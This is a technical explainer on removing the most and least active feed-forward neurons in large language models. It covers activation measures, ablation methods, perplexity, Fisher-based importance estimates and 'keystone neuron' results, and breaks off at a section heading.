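# Removing the Most and Least Active Feed-Forward Neurons in Large Language Models

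## Feed-forward neurons, activation size and removal

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that revise a long vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block first adds information from earlier tokens to this vector. A feed-forward block then uses thousands of hidden units, or neurons, to process each token's vector separately, and adds the result to that vector.

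On a typical token, a few feed-forward neurons output large numbers and most output numbers close to zero. Researchers can switch off the most active neurons, or the least active ones, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Some do this to learn how a model divides its work. Others want a smaller model, since a spare neuron wastes memory and computing time. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) instead removed neurons to delete one skill, such as writing code, while keeping the rest.

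### The layer as a sum over neurons

A plain feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant bias terms,

$$y = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, h)$$

where $h$ is the (usually normalised) residual stream vector and $y$ is what the layer adds back to the stream. The function $f$ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or GELU, a smoother relative of it.

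Each neuron owns one row of $W_{in}$ and one column of $W_{out}$. The row, multiplied with $h$, gives a single number, the pre-activation, and $f$ turns this into the neuron's activation $a_i$. The column is the neuron's write vector $v_i$. Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector, so the layer's output is

$$y = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m$$

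with one term for each of the $m$ neurons. The write vectors stay the same for every input; only the activations change. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, built their analysis on this sum. They point out that a model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons makes 30,000 such additions for every token, only a few of them with a high weight.

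Most recent open models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several kinds, among them SwiGLU:

$$y = W_{down}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\, h) \odot W_{up}\, h\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$, also called Swish, is another smooth function similar to ReLU. A gated neuron therefore has two input rows. The result from one passes through SiLU and then multiplies the result from the other. This layer has three matrices instead of the plain layer's two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still predicted held-out text better, with a loss of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU is now standard in model families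 such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

The output of a gated feed-forward layer is still a sum over its neurons. *Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) treats a gated neuron as one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix, and the neuron's activation still multiplies a fixed write vector. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, and a GELU neuron's is at most slightly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. For example, suppose the gate row gives 3 and the up row gives −2. SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86, and multiplying by −2 gives an activation of about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its write vector from the residual stream. If the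 gate row gives −3 instead, SiLU returns about −0.14 and the activation is only about 0.28.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation has no meaning on its own, though. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both the up row and the write vector doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. Measures of activation size for gated neurons should therefore use absolute or squared values.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons per layer, or 458,752 neurons in total. Each neuron has three weight vectors of length 4,096, and these vectors contain about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. One percent of a layer is 143 neurons. Many of the removal experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, which has these dimensions.

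### Other things that papers call neurons

The hidden units are worth singling out because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) argue in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that this encourages meaningful features to line up with individual units. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such property. But papers use the word "neuron" for different objects, and a careless reader can end up comparing them as if they were the same.

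*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B as having 4,096 neurons per layer, which is the width of the residual stream. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) call each row or column of any weight matrix a neuron, including those in attention, and count 1,245,184 in the same model, or 38,912 per layer. The per-layer figure fits 10,240 outputs of the attention matrices plus twice 14,336, but the second 14,336 could be the outputs of the gate matrix or the inputs of the down matrix. By "activation" they mean the number that comes out of the matrix before any nonlinearity. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report more than 1.1 billion neurons in a model of 72 billion parameters, while Llama 3 70B, which is nearly the same size, has about 2.3 million hidden units.

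"A neuron in the down projection" can mean an output of the down matrix rather than a hidden unit. Such an output is one coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Setting it to zero removes the same entry from all 14,336 write vectors, whereas removing a hidden unit removes one whole write vector and leaves the others unchanged. Both experiments can be informative, but a dramatic result for one is little evidence about the other.

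### Measures of size

The term "high-norm neuron" is just as ambiguous. A neuron's activation norm summarises its activations over many tokens, usually as the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared activation over $T$ tokens.

$$\mathrm{RMS}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i(t)^2}$$

Pochinkov and Schoots tried this measure alongside the mean absolute activation, the standard deviation and the firing frequency, which is the share of tokens on which the activation exceeds zero. For deleting coding skill, the choice of measure made little difference in the feed-forward layers of OPT models but a substantial difference in those of Galactica models. Firing frequency suits ReLU models, where a silent neuron outputs exactly zero. A SwiGLU neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so a researcher must choose the absolute activation below which it counts as silent.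 Another measure is the peak, the largest absolute activation on any token.

All of these measures ignore the write vector. The contribution norm includes it by multiplying the absolute activation by the length of the write vector, $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, which gives the size of what the neuron adds to the layer's output. Geva and colleagues used it to pick the dominant neurons in each layer. The weight norm is the length of the incoming or outgoing weight vector and can be computed without any text. Ji and colleagues use this norm to define the "high-norm neurons" they remove as a control.

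Two invented neurons show how much the measures can differ. Neuron A outputs 1 on each of 100 tokens. Neuron B outputs 20 on one of those tokens and 0 on the other 99. A's write vector has length 3, and B's has length 0.5.

| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 100% | 1% | A |
| Mean absolute activation | 1.0 | 0.2 | A |
| Root mean square activation | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |
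| Peak | 1.0 | 20.0 | B |
| Standard deviation | 0.0 | 1.99 | B |
| Outgoing weight norm | 3.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Contribution norm (root mean square) | 3.0 | 1.0 | A |

Suppose neuron A is moderately active on every token, while neuron B is strongly active on one token in a hundred. B can have the higher root mean square activation even though A has the higher mean absolute activation. Removing the "more active" neuron then disturbs one token in a hundred by the first measure and every token by the second. Real neurons are rarely this extreme, but any measure that squares activations gives more weight to rare, large spikes relative to steady, moderate output.

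### Removing a neuron

The simplest way to remove a neuron is zero ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero while the model runs and leaves all others in the layer unchanged. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a recent use of it. Zeroing neuron $i$ changes the layer's output by exactly $-a_i v_i$, a vector whose length is the contribution norm. When a group of neurons is removed, these changes add as vectors, so they can reinforce or partly cancel one another. Later layers also receive an altered residual stream, so their neurons' activations change too.

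Structured pruning permanently removes a neuron. In a SwiGLU layer, this means deleting the neuron's rows from the gate and up matrices and its column from the down matrix. The pruned model computes the same function as the zero-ablated one, but with smaller matrices.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some dataset, $\bar a_i$. The output changes by $-(a_i - \bar a_i)\,v_i$, so this removes the neuron's variation but keeps its constant part. For neuron A above, zero ablation removes a vector of length 3 from every token, while mean ablation changes nothing. How often this choice matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the drops in grammatical accuracy from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in most of the models tested, where the units' average activations are very close to zero.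 The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero. Experimenters sometimes substitute other values. For example, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) used the mean from text in another language.

### Perplexity

Researchers mostly use perplexity to measure the damage from removing neurons. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a lower value means better predictions. A model with an average loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of $e^{2.0} = 7.39$, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. If removing some neurons raises the average loss to 2.1, perplexity rises to 8.17.

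Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a rise of 0.1 nats always multiplies it by about 1.105. From a starting loss of 5.0, that would take perplexity from 148 to 164, a rise of 16 points, compared with less than one point in the first example. Ratios of perplexity are therefore easier to compare than differences. Qin and colleagues use the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of damaged to intact perplexity, and count a set of neurons as critical when removing it raises perplexity at least tenfold, which is a rise in loss of at least 2.3 nats. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above about 128,000 is worse than that of a model that gives every token the same probability.

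Perplexities from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the text and on details such as the length of the blocks it is split into. For the intact Llama-3.1-8B on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Cherilyn and Safaai report 6.2, while Ji and colleagues report 9.59. A model with a perplexity of 9.6 after neurons were removed would therefore look badly damaged relative to the first baseline but almost unchanged relative to the second.

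### The test, and what it is meant to decide

The experimenter first runs the intact model on calibration data and records every neuron's activations. The calibration dataset can be small. Cherilyn and Safaai used 64 passages of 512 tokens each, just under 33,000 tokens in total, from the WikiText-2 training set.

The next step is to rank the neurons by one of the measures above, either within each layer or across the whole model. Typical activation sizes differ between layers, so a single ranking across the model can draw most of its top neurons from a few layers with large activations. The effect of removing them then reflects the role of those layers as much as the neurons' activity. Ranking within each layer spreads the removals evenly across layers, but it selects some neurons whose activations are large only relative to others in a layer with small activations.

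The experimenter then removes the top $k$ or bottom $k$ neurons and measures perplexity on text not used for the ranking. Cherilyn and Safaai used the WikiText-2 test set, in blocks of 2,048 tokens. The experimenter can remove the neurons all at once or in rounds. Pochinkov and Schoots preferred to remove 2% of the neurons per round and repeat the measurements after each round, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a removed part.

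The last step is to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons and measure again, as a control. Without this control, a doubling of perplexity after removing the top 1% is little evidence that those neurons are especially important, because removing any 1% might have the same effect. Results can vary between random draws, so several draws are better than one.

The test addresses two hypotheses. The first is that the most active neurons matter most, so removing them should hurt the model far more than removing random ones. The second is that the least active neurons are unnecessary, so removing them should hurt less than random removal, perhaps hardly at all. Both are plausible because the layer's output is a sum over neurons, and if their write vectors have similar lengths, a neuron with a small activation can change that sum only slightly.

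A neuron's activation size can still be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. A neuron that fires on one token in ten thousand, say to supply a rare surname, would fire about three times in a calibration set of 33,000 tokens. It could rank near the bottom, yet removing it may make the model's predictions much worse on those three tokens. A very active neuron may push the residual stream in a direction that later layers barely use. Measures of loss sensitivity are meant to catch such cases by using activations and gradients together to estimate how much the loss would rise if a neuron were removed.

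Researchers compared removing top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons in other networks before they did so in transformers. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made the comparison in LSTMs, an earlier kind of network that processes text in sequence, trained for translation and for language modelling. Their neurons were coordinates of the network's hidden state. They trained three copies of each model on different thirds of the data and ranked a neuron highly if some neuron in another copy behaved much like it, reasoning that independently trained networks would all learn what the task requires. Zeroing the top 50 translation neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches a human one, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. The language models showed the same pattern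 in perplexity.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons using only one model, by the variance of their activations and by the activations' distance from the mean. Both measures are closely related to activation size, and both worked less well than the cross-model ranking. Their top 50 neurons overlapped with its top 50 by less than 10%, and removing them did less damage.

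## What the mathematics says about activation size and importance

The damage from removing a neuron depends on the size of the vector it adds to the layer's output and on how strongly the loss responds to changes along that vector's direction. Activation size is informative only about the first factor. A short calculation combines both factors into an estimate of the damage and gives the conditions under which activation size alone is enough.

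### The loss after one removal

Take a neuron with activation $a$ and write vector $v$, and multiply its activation by a number $m$ that is 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal. Going from 1 to 0 changes the layer's output by $-av$. If $L(m)$ is the loss, a Taylor expansion estimates its value at $m=0$ from its slope and curvature at $m=1$:

$$L(0) - L(1) \approx -L'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} L''(1)$$

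Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which is how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of that output rises. The gradient with respect to the neuron's activation is then $s = v \cdot g$, and the slope is $L'(1) = as$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $s$ for every neuron in one pass.

On a single token, the first-order term, $-as$, can have either sign, since some tokens become easier to predict without the neuron. Over many tokens, it should average to about zero in a trained model. Multiplying the activation by $m$ has the same effect as multiplying the write vector by $m$, and training has already adjusted the write vector's weights. If making the vector 1% longer or shorter lowered the average loss, training would already have made that change. So at a minimum of the average loss, $\mathbb{E}[as] = 0$, where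 $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens.

Real models meet this condition only roughly. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, keeps the write vector slightly shorter than it would be if training minimised the loss alone, so removing the neuron still raises the loss slightly to first order. Calibration text also differs from training text. *MoreauPruner* (2024) repeats this point from earlier work on pruning language models, and scores weights by the first-order term alone because second derivatives take too much computation at that scale. In *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, however, Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) found that including the first-order term made their pruning worse for networks that predict where people look in an image.

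If the first-order term is close to zero, the cost of removal comes mostly from the curvature. Computing it directly would take a matrix of second derivatives with $4{,}096^2$, or about 17 million, entries per token in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A result from statistics avoids this. With the loss written as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the actual next token, differentiating twice with respect to $m$ gives

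$$L'' = \left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^2 - \frac{p''}{p}$$

The first part is the squared slope, $(as)^2$. Suppose that next tokens occur as often as the model predicts. Averaging $p''/p$ then amounts to adding up $p''$ over the whole vocabulary, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average curvature therefore equals the average squared slope, a quantity known as the Fisher information, and the estimated rise in loss is

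$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(as)^2\big]$$

Theis and colleagues derived the estimate in this form, and Cherilyn and Safaai apply it to feed-forward neurons with one change. Theis and colleagues sum $as$ over all positions in an image before squaring, while Cherilyn and Safaai square it at each token, which leaves out any interaction between removing the neuron at one token and removing it at another.

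### Origins and limits of the estimate

The idea goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989), which deleted single weights from a network that read handwritten postcodes. The paper estimated each weight's "saliency", the rise in error from deleting it, as half the squared weight times the curvature of the error with respect to that weight. This estimate assumes that training has converged, that deletions don't interact, and that the error is close to quadratic. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, as other researchers had done. The summed saliencies predicted the error well for about the first 800 deletions, some 30% of the weights, but underestimated it after that.

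In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to whole neurons in image classifiers, using a multiplier like $m$ on each one. They defined importance as the squared change in loss, which is $(as)^2$ to first order. This gives essentially the same ranking without the argument about curvature. They also removed neurons one at a time to measure the true effects. In ResNet-101, a widely used image network, the rank correlation between score and true effect was 0.965 across all layers, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ranking by the size of the neurons' weights gave a correlation of 0.587.

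Those are good results, but a Taylor expansion is only reliable for small changes, and setting an activation to zero can be a large one. Suppose a model gives "York" a probability of 99% after "New", and "York" does follow in 99% of such passages. The log-odds of "York", $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, are about 4.6. Suppose also that one neuron contributes 0.6 to these log-odds. Then $as$ is $-0.006$ when "York" follows and $0.594$ when something else does. These values average to zero, as they should, and half their mean square gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.0018. The true average rise from removing the neuron is 0.0022, so the estimate is decent.

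If the neuron supplies 6 instead of 0.6 and the intact model still gives "York" a probability of 99%, the estimate grows a hundredfold, to 0.18 nats. But removing the neuron cuts that probability to 20% and raises the average loss by 1.55 nats, nearly nine times the estimate. The estimate is too low because the gradient is small when the model is confident, and this neuron is what makes the model confident. The estimate can also be too high. If the intact probability were 50%, removing the same neuron would raise the average loss by 2.3 nats, while the estimate would be 4.5.

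### When activation size ranks importance

Suppose that, on every token, one neuron has an activation of 10 and a gradient of size 0.01, while another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of size 1. The estimate is $\tfrac12 (10 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.005$ for the first neuron and $\tfrac12 (0.5 \times 1)^2 = 0.125$ for the second. By this estimate, the second neuron is 25 times more important, even though its activation is 20 times smaller.

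Activation size would rank the two correctly if their gradients were similar. More exactly, the mean in the estimate splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[(as)^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] + \mathrm{Cov}(a^2, s^2)$$

where the covariance is positive if the neuron tends to be strongly active on the tokens where the loss is sensitive to it. Ranking neurons by root mean square activation is the same as ranking them by estimated importance if all of them have the same mean squared gradient and the covariances are small.

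The gradient is $s = v \cdot g = \lVert v \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the write vector $v$ and the gradient $g$ at the layer's output. Similar gradients therefore require write vectors with similar lengths and similar angles to $g$. The contribution norm, $|a|\,\lVert v\rVert$, corrects for differences in length but not in angle.

Cherilyn and Safaai's measurements suggest that the covariance can be important too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons account for 40.2% of total loss sensitivity, or 38.3% if the covariance is ignored by multiplying the average squared activation by the average squared gradient. In Llama-3.1-70B, the corresponding figures are 61.4% and 32.1%. Much of the concentration in the larger model therefore comes from large activations and large gradients occurring on the same tokens, which cannot be detected from average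 activations alone. In both models, the rankings by activation and by loss sensitivity agree only loosely.

### The same function with different activations

There is a more basic problem with activation size. In a gated layer, the up row enters the activation as a plain multiplier. Multiply a neuron's up row by 10 and its activation becomes ten times larger on every input. Divide its write vector by 10 and the neuron adds exactly what it added before. The model's predictions stay the same for every possible text, but the neuron's activation norm is now ten times as large. For an invented neuron on one token, the numbers might be:

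| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of up row | 1 | 10 |
| Activation | 0.5 | 5 |
| Length of write vector | 2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution norm | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Fisher-style estimate | 0.02 | 0.02 |

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that neurons in a SwiGLU layer can be rescaled without changing the layer's function. Since each neuron can have its own scaling factor, one could put a layer's neurons in any order of activation norm without changing the model's predictions. Rescaling can reorder them by outgoing weight norm just as easily. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cherilyn and Safaai found a median rank correlation of −0.003 between outgoing weight norm and loss sensitivity.

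Gradients alone have the same defect. Kim rescaled neurons in three layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and ranked the 5,632 neurons in each layer by the size of their weight gradients. The top 128 before and after rescaling typically shared only about 35% of their members, although the model's function was the same. Rescaling leaves the product of activation and gradient unchanged because the two factors of 10 cancel. The contribution norm is unchanged for the same reason.

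Scaling a row up and the write vector down by the same factor leaves the function exactly unchanged only where the activation is proportional to the row. That holds for the up row of any gated layer, whichever nonlinearity the gate uses, and flipping the signs of the up row and write vector is the case where the factor is −1. It also holds for a plain ReLU layer with any positive factor, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. It fails for the gate row, because SiLU(1) is 0.73 while SiLU(10) is almost exactly 10 rather than 7.3. It also fails for a plain GELU layer, because GELU(1) is 0.84 while GELU(10) is 10. The rescaling almost works for large positive inputs, where GELU is nearly a straight line, but many inputs are near zero, where it doesn't.

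The incoming weight norm is also ambiguous. Transformers normalise the residual stream before each feed-forward layer and multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. Shirodkar (2026) notes in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* that one can multiply this scale by a factor and divide the weights that read the coordinate by the same factor. This changes the lengths of the incoming rows but not the activations or the function.

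In practice, training doesn't pick the factors arbitrarily. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so among all the versions of a neuron that do the same thing, it favours the cheapest. If $w$ is the up row, the penalty after rescaling by $c$ is proportional to

$$c^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{c^2}$$

This sum is smallest when $c^2 = \lVert v \rVert / \lVert w \rVert$, which makes the two lengths equal. For a neuron whose up row and write vector both have length 1, the sum is 2. Rescaling by 10 raises it to 100.01. *PathProx* (2022) calls the general result the neural balance theorem. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives this short proof for units that scale the way ReLU neurons do.

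The theorem applies to networks that have fully minimised the penalised loss, and large models are not trained that far. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that the randomness of ordinary gradient descent also pushes the two lengths towards approximate equality. But many language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately, and Shirodkar argues that Adam drifts along the directions that change the weights without changing the function. In the one set of measurements that Kim reports on public models, paired attention matrices were already close to balanced, needing rescaling by factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Feed-forward neurons might be less balanced. Kim also notes that tools for storing models at lower precision rescale paired weights to even out extreme values, so a compressed copy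 of a model can have different activation norms from the original.

Even perfect balance would not make activation norm and contribution norm equal. Balance fixes the ratio between the lengths of a neuron's up row and write vector, but both lengths can still vary from neuron to neuron. In a balanced neuron, the activation is proportional to $\lVert v \rVert$ and the contribution to $\lVert v \rVert^2$. Suppose two balanced neurons receive equally strong signals, but one has vectors three times as long. Its activation is three times as large and its contribution nine times as large, so activation size ranks the two neurons correctly but understates the difference in their contributions.

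### Steady output and varying output

Two neurons with the same activation norm can also do very different jobs. The mean squared activation splits into a steady part and a varying part:

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] = \bar a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a)$$

A neuron that outputs 2 on every token has a squared mean of 4 and a variance of 0. A neuron that outputs 20 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a squared mean of 0.04 and a variance of 3.96. All of the first neuron's activation norm comes from its mean, while 99% of the second neuron's comes from its variance.

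A neuron with a large but constant activation adds the same vector, $\bar a v$, to every token, as a bias term would. Llama-style feed-forward layers usually have no bias terms, so such a neuron can serve as one. Its activation carries no information about the current token, and a constant vector could replace its output without changing the model's behavior. Zeroing it may still be very harmful, because later layers were trained with that vector present. Zero ablation can therefore show that a high-norm neuron is indispensable, but not whether the model depends on the neuron's response to the text or only on its average activation.

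Mean ablation separates the two possibilities because it keeps $\bar a v$ and removes only the variation. The average squared change in the layer's output is $(\bar a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a))\lVert v \rVert^2$ under zero ablation and $\mathrm{Var}(a)\lVert v \rVert^2$ under mean ablation. Cherilyn and Safaai found that replacing the activations of the most loss-sensitive neurons with their means had a catastrophic effect, while doing the same to random neurons had a negligible effect, so the most loss-sensitive neurons do more than add a constant bias.

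### Removing many neurons at once

Experiments usually remove hundreds or thousands of neurons together, and the cost of a set is generally not the sum of the costs of its members. Write $q_i = a_i s_i$ for each neuron. For two neurons, the Fisher-style estimate becomes

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q_1 + q_2)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[q_1^2] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[q_2^2] + \mathbb{E}[q_1 q_2]$$

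If the neurons are duplicates, then $q_1 = q_2$ and removing both does four times as much damage as removing one. If their effects are uncorrelated and they are equally important, removing both does twice as much damage as removing one. If their effects always cancel, so that $q_2 = -q_1$, removing both does no damage, though removing either alone would.

Removing one of two duplicate neurons still increases the loss, contrary to the common intuition that a neuron with a copy is redundant. The remaining copy doesn't double its output to compensate, although later layers sometimes compensate in part. Under a quadratic loss, the first removal increases the loss by one unit and the second by three more. A score computed on the intact model assigns one unit to each neuron, so it misses half of the total increase of four units.

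Correlations matter most when researchers remove a large group of quiet neurons. Suppose they remove half of a layer's feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or 7,168 neurons, and each would do the same tiny amount of damage if removed alone. If the effects are uncorrelated, the total damage is 7,168 times that amount. If the average correlation between pairs is just 0.001, the total is about eight times as large, because there are nearly 26 million pairs. Small individual scores are therefore weak evidence that a large group can be removed safely.

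Pruning researchers have known about this from the start. Le Cun and colleagues said their predictions failed beyond 30% partly because of interactions. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, objected to ignoring interactions at all. Molchanov and colleagues usually removed about 2% of neurons at a time and recomputed the scores in between. When they instead removed 10,000 neurons from ResNet-101 in one step, the error rate after retraining was 25.3%, 0.68 percentage points higher than with gradual removal. In *GLASS*, Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025) score language model neurons by the average of $|as|$, and caution that this score ranks neurons but does not estimate the effect of removing a whole set.

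### Equal counts and equal amounts of activation

The usual test removes the same number of neurons from the top and bottom of the ranking, but these two sets hold very unequal amounts of activation. Cherilyn and Safaai report that the most active 1% of neurons account for 27.0% of the total squared activation in Llama-3.1-8B and 21.1% in Llama-3.1-70B. In the 8B model, the other 99% share the remaining 73%, an average of 0.74% for each 1% of neurons. The least active 1% can't hold more than this average and probably hold far less, so removing the top 1% removes at least about 37 times as much squared activation as removing the bottom 1%. A random control doesn't fix the imbalance, because a random 1% of neurons holds about 1% of the squared activation on average.

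Removing equal numbers of the most and least active neurons is the right comparison for someone who wants a smaller model, because every neuron takes up the same memory. But it is a poor way to find out whether the most active neurons do something special, because removing them could cause more damage simply by changing the layer's output more.

To answer that question, the experimenter could instead remove the least active neurons until they account for the same 27% of squared activation. In the 8B model, this would mean removing at least 37% of the layer, or more than 5,200 neurons, compared with 143 from the top. Matching squared contribution norms would be better still, because they don't depend on how each neuron is scaled.

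If all neurons had similar gradients, with no covariance between activation and gradient and no correlation between neurons, the Fisher-style estimate of damage would be proportional to the squared activation removed. In this matched comparison, removing the 143 most active neurons would then do about as much damage as removing the 5,200 or more least active ones. If removing the most active set did much more damage, the size of its activations could not fully explain the difference.

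## Removing the most active neurons

Switching off fewer than a hundred of a language model's most active neurons can ruin its ability to predict text. Ji and colleagues zeroed 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. Its perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, rose from 11.78 to 522. Zeroing 90 random neurons raised it only to 11.83. Ji and colleagues call the first 90 "keystone neurons" and report similar sets in 18 other models.

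### Four prompts and a ranking

The researchers gave each model four prompts: a multiple-choice exam question, a competition maths problem, a request for a short Python function and a school maths problem in Chinese. The model wrote a full answer to each. For every neuron, they averaged the absolute activation over the tokens of each answer, then selected the top fraction of neurons in each matrix of each layer. They kept only the neurons selected on all four prompts. They then zeroed a growing share of these neurons, starting with the most active, until the model collapsed.

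The method therefore removes neurons in order of activation alone and uses the damage to determine where to stop. The stopping points range from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. The sets of neurons hardly depend on the prompts. With five separate groups of four prompts, the sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shared 97% of their combined members on average, and the lowest figure for any model was 74%.

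The table gives perplexity on C4 and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Neurons removed | C4 perplexity: intact | Keystone removed | Random removed | MMLU: intact | Keystone removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 11.78 | 522 | 11.83 | 71.3% | 0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 9.70 | 1,939 | 13.31 | 62.7% | 0% | 60.4% |
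| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 12.42 | 18,824 | 13.83 | 75.7% | 0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 15.74 | 19.53 | 17.15 | 82.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 96 | 297 | 50,938 | 255 | 38.7% | 0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,090 | 27.26 | 7,068 | 417 | 65.4% | 0% | 64.5% |

Scores on the other three benchmarks, which test maths, multilingual maths and programming, also fell to zero in every model.

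The 90 neurons are not simply the 90 most active hidden units, because Ji and colleagues count attention outputs as neurons and measure activations before the nonlinearity. Zeroing an output of the up matrix removes a hidden unit, since the unit's activation is that output multiplied by the SiLU of the gate output. But a large up output doesn't guarantee a large activation. If the up row gives 20 and the gate row gives −8, SiLU turns the −8 into about −0.003, and the activation is only about −0.05. Such a neuron could rank near the top while adding almost nothing to the layer's output.

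### What a score of zero means

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. A score of exactly zero almost certainly means that the model gave no answer the scoring program could read. Ji and colleagues found the neurons using exam prompts that require a single line in a fixed format. If the evaluation prompts also required this, a model that repeated itself or never finished would score zero even if it could still pick the right options.

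Removing Qwen3-8B's 126 keystone neurons raised the loss by only 0.2 nats on C4 and 0.4 nats on WikiText-2, where perplexity rose from 15.69 to 23.74, but the damaged model scores zero on MMLU. The intact Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model of the same family, predicts both texts worse, with perplexities of 30 and 34, yet it scores 53% on MMLU. The damaged Qwen3-8B can evidently no longer produce a usable answer, though it still predicts text fairly well. This may be partly because perplexity is measured one token at a time, with the correct preceding text supplied, whereas a model writing an answer has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

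Perplexity can also rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. Removing 2,090 random neurons from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised C4 perplexity from 27 to 417, but MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Gemma-3-1B-IT started with a perplexity of about 300, implausibly high for a working model, and removing random neurons lowered it to 255 on C4 and from 299 to 115 on WikiText-2. Something about the perplexity measurement probably doesn't suit Gemma.

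The paper may also contain a copying error. The random control for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has perplexities of 11.83 on C4 and 17.76 on WikiText-2, almost the same as the 11.83 and 17.77 for the intact Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a different model.

The main Llama result doesn't depend on that row. In a separate experiment on the same 8B model, Ji and colleagues removed increasing numbers of random neurons. Removing 64 gave a C4 perplexity of 11.66, and removing 1,408 gave 11.98. Removing the 90 keystone neurons gave a perplexity of 522, while removing 71,936 random neurons, about 800 times as many, gave 447.

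### Controls for weight norm and location

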